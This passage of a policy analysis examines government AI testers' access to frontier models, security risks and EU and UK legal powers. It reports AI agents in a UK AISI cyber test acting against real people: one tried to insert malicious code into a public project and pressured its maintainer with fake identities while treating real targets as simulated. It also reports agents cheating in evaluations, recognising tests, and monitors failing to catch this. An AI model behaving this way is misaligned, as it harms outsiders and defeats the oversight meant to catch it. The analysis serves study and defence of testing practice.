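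At the same meeting, officials told companies they were considering adding open models later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. By 13 August the White House was preparing to do so, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026). Officials hadn't published the framework, so the public couldn't check whether the exemption was still in place.

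## How secure are the testers' own systems, and does that limit their access?

The developer of a closed model has a reason to limit what testers get, because a tester's mistake could make it lose control of the model. Models that anyone can download don't carry this risk. Developers got a further reason for caution in July 2026, when agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations outside the test.

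### What a developer risks by lending a model

Someone who steals a tester's login can use the model until the developer cancels the account, while someone who steals the model's weights can run it indefinitely, remove its safeguards and pass on copies. Government testers normally use closed models through logins, so a breach of their systems would not usually expose the weights.

Each additional organisation with access still adds some risk. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count bodies like AISI in ten other countries. If each of the eleven had, for illustration, an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be about 10%. This is why a developer might refuse access even to a well-run institute.

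In April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a third-party contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an incident record with a machine-written summary. The summary doesn't link the breach to a government testing team.

Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by outside testers unlikely, but they list several ways one could happen. A less obvious way is that testers who work with several developers may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. AISI works with at least four developers. The table matches each kind of access with the risk it adds and a suitable protection, mostly drawn from Charnock and colleagues' paper.

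| What testers get | Main added risk | Possible protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An unreleased model, through a login | A thief uses the login | Accounts that expire automatically, records of who did what |
| A safeguards-off version | A tester or thief misuses it, or an agent harms outsiders | Isolated machines, live monitoring, an emergency stop |
| Fine-tuning or next-token probabilities | A dangerous copy, or clues to the model's design | The developer runs the testers' tools on its own servers |
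| Activations or weights | Permanent loss of the model | Testing at the developer's site by vetted staff, secure enclaves |
| Internal documents | Leaked trade secrets or security details | Supervised reading rooms, confidentiality contracts |

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that lets testers analyse a model without being able to copy it. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations. Simpler protections take up the developer's staff time, and the developer may not have people with the right experience.

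Some protections also make testers less independent. A team that works in the developer's building has even less chance of keeping its test questions private, and a government might refuse to bring classified questions there. Testing at a government site avoids both problems, but then the developer has to trust the government's security.

### The weaknesses AISI found in its own platform

In July 2026 AISI published the results of a two-week search for weaknesses in its research platform. Its engineers used AI models to attack a staging copy, which had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. This covers both a dishonest employee and an outsider who has taken over an employee's machine.

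The models found critical flaws that AISI hadn't known about. The most striking was a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without any action by the victims. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

The real platform had the same flaws, and AISI fixed them. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one caught some of it. AISI doesn't say in its account whether anyone had used the flaws before, or whether an attacker could have reached a developer's model through them. Developers would want to know both, because the platform also handles AISI's requests to their models.

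In April AISI had reported a different kind of leak. An open-source agent that it ran in a sandbox on the platform worked out which organisation it was in, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite measures AISI had taken to prevent this.

### The July incident

Three weeks after AISI published the platform study, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The team investigated and found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes.

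The agents were part of a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models made 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents went beyond their task on the live internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledged that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on alert people, not on a technical barrier.

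Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in 44 runs combined. The nine Mythos 5 runs don't show reliably how often the model would do this, because one agent left messages and materials online that later agents found and used. An open internet connection can therefore also distort the statistics, since testers assume that repeated runs don't affect each other.

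#### Why it happened

The agents reached the internet without breaking out of their sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. The models presumably ran on their developers' servers as usual, but their commands ran on AISI's machines, so AISI's network controls determined what they could reach. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers doesn't protect outsiders from this kind of damage.

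AISI identified several mistakes of its own. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs with the correct prompt. AISI hadn't told the agents not to target outsiders, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

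AISI had some warning, having reported a week before the alert that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating in a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but it showed that agents were already using methods their testers hadn't intended.

### What AISI changed

AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. It also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It notified GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, and published its report on 4 August. It then paused its riskiest cyber tests.

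On 1 October AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. AISI had made the three changes it promised in August, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre:

- It tightened its controls on internet access. AISI had already used detailed network controls in its other tests, and now staff must justify giving an agent internet access at all.
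- It introduced monitoring that watches a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- It reassessed how it designs tests and their environments, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

AISI described this as the first phase of the work, and the word "most" implies that some testing hadn't restarted. AISI had also promised to search its past tests for similar behaviour.

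The pause lasted about two months and included September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. With early access, AISI could have tested the model's safeguards and run less risky cyber tests before launch, but it couldn't have run its riskiest ones. Anthropic's decision therefore affected cyber testing less than it would have without the pause.

#### Why instructions aren't enough

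AISI then studied why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In the incident, the model had described the real people it was targeting as simulated characters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped it. They took the agent's record from just before the attack and summarised it, as AISI's software does in long runs. They then added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from there, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

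After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it went back to the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They note that testers would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where it might work better.

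Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 stood out for how often it gave invalid reasons to believe that the maintainer was simulated.

These results support containment that works regardless of how a model behaves, which AISI called essential in its October follow-up. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting permissions, using short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and rehearsing the emergency shutdown.

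Live monitoring is a less dependable protection than network controls, which can block a connection regardless of what the model writes. Monitors often read a model's reasoning to judge whether its actions are acceptable, and that reasoning may look harmless if the model has wrongly concluded that its targets are simulated. In December, AISI reported that models were becoming harder to monitor in other ways too.

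### Developers have had similar incidents

Anthropic, which lent AISI the model behind most of the July actions, has had its own containment failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The same outside partner built all four tests. In each, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

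Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

AISI's record looks reasonable compared with Anthropic's. AISI detected its incident within about three days of the first unsanctioned action, while Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. But AISI had deliberately connected agents to the internet with their cyber filters off, whereas Anthropic's models got online by accident. AISI's incident also involved prolonged deception of real people, which AISI had not seen before.

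Both organisations published what happened, which makes them look worse than testers or developers that didn't look for incidents or kept quiet about them. If developers punished AISI for its report, other testing teams would have a reason to hide their own incidents. Outsiders can't tell how often teams already hide them.

The two organisations also agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group would see versions with sensitive information removed. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. Developers and testers could use similar arrangements to share other sensitive material.

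### Did the incident cost AISI access?

Anthropic reportedly paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incident. This is the closest known case of a developer restricting outside testing for security reasons, but no one has reported that AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 because of it. Kelly's account of the White House request in September doesn't mention AISI's security as a reason.

Public explanations for limited access may be incomplete. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so a developer can refuse without giving a reason. A developer with doubts about AISI's security might also prefer to raise them privately.

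The access AISI received after the July incident is better evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues ran Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with their cyber filters off and could read their full reasoning, so AISI did eventually get access to both models. By November, it was again testing new models before release with safeguards off. The incident doesn't seem to have led developers to withhold their least protected models from AISI for long.

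Security probably limits white-box access much more, and did so long before the July incident. AISI's improved network controls help protect outsiders from agents, but they don't show that model weights worth billions of dollars would be safe on its machines. A developer would want evidence about the risk of theft, such as the results of repeated attempts to break into the platform. AISI plans to repeat its own exercise.

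### Isolation against realism

The safest cyber test has no connection to the outside world, but real attackers use the internet to look up information and download tools. An agent tested in isolation may therefore fail at something it could do with internet access.

The lack of internet access matters more when a model fails a test than when it succeeds. The Astra models broke into Zero Energy without it, so a connection couldn't have made the finding much more alarming. When a model fails, testers have to ask whether it lacked the ability or just a tool it could have downloaded. AISI can reduce this doubt by putting common tools inside the sandbox or allowing connections only to chosen sites. Each site it allows makes the test a little more like a real attack but adds another possible route to outsiders.

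Testers can also simulate the internet, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, but a model may recognise the simulation. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from their reconstruction of the incident because it did so too often for them to trust the results. They also suspect that Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models partly because it more often realised that it might be in an alignment test. A model can therefore seem better behaved in a safe simulation than it would be outside.

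Using a real network doesn't remove this problem either, because Mythos 5 decided that real people were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes nothing is real.

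## Would legal powers, reserved computers or shared access reduce the dependence?

Tighter security gives a developer less reason to refuse a testing team, but the developer can still refuse. Governments and researchers have proposed several ways to limit this power to refuse. A law could compel access, outside assessors could do part of the work, testers could be guaranteed a share of a public supercomputer, and countries could share the access they already have.

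Claude Mythos 5.1 is a hard case for all of these remedies. Anthropic launched it in September 2026 for American organisations only, and AISI did not get access to it before release. A remedy limited to models on general sale would not have covered it.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of models advanced enough to pose "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or chemical incidents, must also assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

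The AI Office's powers build up in steps:

1. Under Article 91, it asks a developer for documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of the system, because the office can't judge a developer without knowing what its models can do.
2. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.
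3. Under Article 92, it may evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds: the documents weren't enough to judge whether the developer is following the law, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt the second kind by raising an alert. The office must consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, before either kind.
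4. Under Article 93, it can ask for corrective measures.

A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

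The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules for evaluations. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules cover most of what AISI has to negotiate for. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can require the developer to stop logging the Commission's tests where necessary to keep them confidential. The developer must also remove technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

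The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the service in its decision, whereas a British team that needs a higher rate limit to finish testing before a launch has to ask the developer for it.

On paper, Article 92 allows far more access to a closed model than any AISI has described. But it is a power to investigate and doesn't set up routine testing before each release. The office needs one of the two grounds and has to consult the Board, which could easily take longer than the few days testers often get before a launch.

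The Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law. This power gives developers a strong reason to cooperate early, even if the Commission never uses it.

### How far the Commission has gone

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not raised the idea of a recall over specific incidents before.

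OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during cyber tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

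By late November the Commission was still collecting information on how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Nobody has publicly reported an Article 92 evaluation.

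Four months is a short time for a new enforcement office, so this doesn't show that the power is useless. In Tech Policy Press's *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, a Commission official said the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, and a regulator that wants dialogue will normally ask questions first.

The investigation has also raised doubt about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development that happens before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports lawyers' view that this puts testing outside the Act's reach.

 

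If those lawyers are right, the exemption weakens the power when testers most want it, because a model awaiting release is still in development. But *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an April 2026 analysis by the law firm CMS, points out that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agents reached real companies.

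#### What the powers leave out

Legal powers don't supply staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, counted over 40 people in the safety unit. By either count, the team is less than half the size of AISI's technical staff, and it has to cover the whole EU market.

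Staff can also leave for the companies they test. Chris Canal, who runs the testing firm EquiStamp and has worked with the British and EU governments, told Axios that several British officials he was working with had suddenly resigned and gone to OpenAI (*Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, 2026). A legal right to demand a model doesn't help much if the people who know how to test it now work for its developer.

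The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer over at least the past 12 months, and whether they share owners, staff or resources with one. This protects independence, but most organisations that have tested unreleased models gained that experience by working with developers. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, so the Commission will have to weigh experience against independence for each appointment.

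*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that developers still largely decide what counts as safe, which evaluation settles a question and when to stop testing. An inspector with full access could confirm that a company followed its own criteria without learning why it chose them. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, so that developers would have to disclose their choices without being told what to choose.

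Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies. Embedded staff would have more time with each model and could watch these choices as they happen, but they would depend on the company for their working conditions.

#### A model Europeans can't buy

The Act covers models on the EU market and AI systems whose output someone uses in the EU. In April, when Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview only to selected partners, CMS found it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that its developer had blocked in the EU but that someone elsewhere used to hack European systems.

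The Commission might be able to get access to Mythos 5.1 more easily because it shares an underlying model with Fable 5.1, which was on general sale. If the law treats the two products as one model, the Commission could evaluate that model and demand a version without Fable's filters. Nobody has tested this argument, and it doesn't work for a restricted model with no publicly sold counterpart.

EU law removes a developer's right to refuse the Commission access, but American law could still block that access. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. If it did so again while the Commission was demanding access, the company would have to break either US or EU rules, and its headquarters, staff and computers are mostly within reach of the US authorities.

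### Britain's debate about compulsory testing

Britain has no equivalent of Article 92. On 8 July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament but didn't rule out a law. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that he pointed to AISI's existing early access to recent "core" models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

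That description was fair in July, but it weakened as an argument in September, when AISI missed Mythos 5.1. The government still hasn't committed to compulsory testing.

A law would have to specify whether a developer must hand over only the model or also an agent with tools, login details and a network connection, a question raised in eWeek. AISI tests both bare models and finished products, so if the law covered only one, AISI would still have to negotiate for the other.

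A legal right to early access would also need a minimum test period, such as the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues suggest. Without one, a developer could comply by sending AISI the model two days before launch.

The main objection to letting AISI compel access is that it would become a regulator, which companies would have less reason to help. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the power to another body, which would step in only when a developer refused to cooperate. Companies might still worry that AISI would pass on whatever they told it, so the law would need rules on what information the two bodies could share.

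Parliament could cover models that aren't sold domestically better than the EU does if it placed the duty to submit models for testing on the developer instead of tying it to each model. Any company selling advanced AI in Britain would then have to submit all its strongest models, including those it sold only abroad. Anthropic would have had to submit Mythos 5.1 as a condition of selling Fable 5.1 to British customers. But such a broad law would risk a dispute with the US government, whose officials already regard early access as theirs to grant.

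### Independent assessors

#### Audits required by Illinois

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law of this kind.

A duty of this kind gives the auditor access to the company, but it doesn't in itself give CAISI or any foreign testing team access to a model. Governments could still learn from what the auditors report. Because the duty covers the company, auditors could in principle examine a model that foreigners can't buy. But an annual audit could take place as much as a year after that model's launch, too late to change how the company released it.

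How much an auditor can find depends on what they can see. Brundage and colleagues described the access that each of their four levels of assurance would need, and estimated in January 2026 when each level could be ready.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | Possible date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model as a black box, filters they can switch off, some internal documents | Already possible |
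| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Early 2027 at best |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several separate teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | Late 2027 at best |

The dates for the higher levels assume heavy investment.

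The second level would catch some things that short tests can't, because auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. A developer that lent a strong version for testing and released a different one would be much more likely to get caught.

Private auditors would bring back one kind of dependence, because the company they judge may also pay them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing firms and the companies they audit, and work on standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. They also want a body to oversee the auditors. They argue that governments shouldn't have to supply all the technical skill themselves, which is somewhat persuasive given CAISI's small budget.

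#### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes assessors who take no money from developers. The US government already funds research centres, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of the non-profit MITRE, that work almost entirely for federal agencies. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they have no financial stake in whether a model passes its assessment.

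The federation's proposal addresses Executive Order 14409, which lets the NSA director both help set the classified standard for powerful models and decide which models meet it. The Defense Department would choose research centres to assess models against the standard, and government agencies would still make the final decision. These outside assessors could catch mistakes in the NSA's judgement.

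One objection is that another assessor adds time and cost. The federation replies that these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, which addresses the cost better than the time. The order gives the government at most 30 days with a model, so the centre would have to work alongside the agencies or use up some of their time.

The plan also does little to make the results independent of government. The Defense Department would sponsor the assessors, and officials could presumably keep findings secret. Developers would still take part voluntarily.

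The federation's proposal that NIST publish criteria for "trusted partners" matters more to foreign testers. The order lets the government help choose these partners, who get early access to models, but it doesn't set out who qualifies. The federation wants the criteria to be based on what each partner does. If they covered allied testing teams, AISI could at least find out whether it qualified for a model like Mythos 5.1 and challenge a refusal. However, the federation wrote with American infrastructure companies in mind, and published criteria could explicitly exclude foreigners.

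### A guaranteed share of a supercomputer

AISI has priority on Isambard-AI, but priority doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of time. A reservation would give AISI a set number of chips at short notice, even if others wanted them too.

A tenth of Isambard-AI, about 545 chips, could run 45 copies of GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model, at 12 chips each. AISI's larger set of 96 cyber tasks, with five attempts at 50 million tokens each, would use up to 24 billion tokens. To finish in a week, each copy would have to process about 900 tokens a second, most of them text the agent was rereading. This looks feasible, though the real speed would depend on the software and the length of the agents' notes. The run would use about 90,000 GPU hours, equivalent to nine Gateway awards.

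Reserved computers could speed up slow studies of open models. Testers could repeat a study without asking a cloud company for scarce GPUs, and they could retrain a model or study its activations for as long as they needed. Reserved computers would also protect AISI from a cloud provider that sells its own models.

Reserving time on a public supercomputer would not help with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Testers of those models would need reserved capacity on the developer's machines, and the Commission's right to set a minimum speed comes closest to that. A public supercomputer could host a closed model only if the developer trusted its operator with the weights.

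Other users would object that reserved chips stand idle between tests. The machine's operators could let researchers use them for jobs that can stop and restart, on condition that AISI can take the chips back within hours. Those researchers would lose some time, but much less than if AISI kept the chips to itself permanently. More importantly, AISI may not need the reservation. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on cloud servers, so a modest increase in a testing team's budget might buy the same computing power.

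Reserving computers does not help when the tester lacks access to the model. Even with the whole of Isambard-AI in September, AISI could not have run Mythos 5.1.

### Shared access between governments

Governments could also pool the access they have. The April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes covers joint tests and shared access to models, as well as exchanges of staff and research, according to AISI. In a joint test, like those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the two teams can divide the work in the short time before a launch and check each other's results.

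AISI's other agreements appear more limited. In May 2026, it agreed with Australia's institute to work on good testing practice and share research findings. A joint statement with Germany in June covered developing advanced AI safely and understanding its risks. Model sharing doesn't appear in AISI's summaries of either agreement, and neither country has a leading developer that could supply models.

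The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, also works on testing methods. Its members ran a joint exercise in 2025 on testing agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information, and met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss good practice. Common methods make it easier for one country to trust another's results, but they don't give a country access to models it can't already test.

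The White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American testers had finished, even though the American agreement promised shared access and American organisations had Mythos 5.1. The agreement seems to have given Britain no way to insist on access, so Britain depended on American goodwill rather than on a developer.

Sharing model access also adds to the risk of leaks. To reduce that risk, AISI could give CAISI a set of its private tasks, and CAISI could run them on Mythos 5.1 under its own access and send back the scores. The two teams already know each other's work, and AISI's testing software is free to use. But AISI would have to reveal its questions to CAISI, and it couldn't adjust a test partway through without CAISI's help.

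The US government would also have to allow the scores to be shared. An official who worried about foreigners holding an unreleased model might accept this, since it is a smaller request than access to the model. But the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its reports, which suggests it would be cautious about sharing results too.

The open letter to EU leaders goes further and asks for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. A body with its own staff could hold access on behalf of many countries, so that no single ally decided who saw the findings. It would need the consent of the United States, where the strongest models come from. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen hopes the new Democratic majority in Congress will make a global agreement easier, but expects it to take time.

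### Could compulsion make access worse?

A developer that dislikes a testing law can keep its model out of the country, and whether it does depends mostly on how much it would lose. A company that sells a model to millions of Europeans would lose a lot of revenue by withdrawing it, so it will probably submit to the test. A company that intends a model only for a few American organisations loses nothing by keeping it out of Europe. Legal power is therefore weakest over restricted models, which developers restrict because they are the most dangerous.

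The law could also encourage this kind of restriction. If offering a powerful model to a few European banks or hospitals brought it under the AI Office's authority, a developer might leave them out, and they would be slower to find the flaws in their own systems. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers are already withholding some.

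Developers might also share less with a regulator than with a partner. A company can comply with a formal request by having its lawyers answer only what the Commission asked, and the law cannot make its engineers volunteer useful ideas about how to get the best performance from a model.

The long wait for Mythos 5 at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is only weak evidence that legal powers reduce a government's access to models, because ENISA isn't the EU's AI regulator. Britain's voluntary system also broke down in September, and no law caused the breakdown. The evidence doesn't show that Britain would have lost its access under a compulsory system.

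The companies' own positions are mixed. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight, which they said could prevent a "race to the bottom". In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly asked for a framework covering every highly capable model, open or closed, a source told Axios. A developer that delays a launch for testing loses ground to one that doesn't, so the companies that already cooperate have something to gain from a rule that also binds their competitors.
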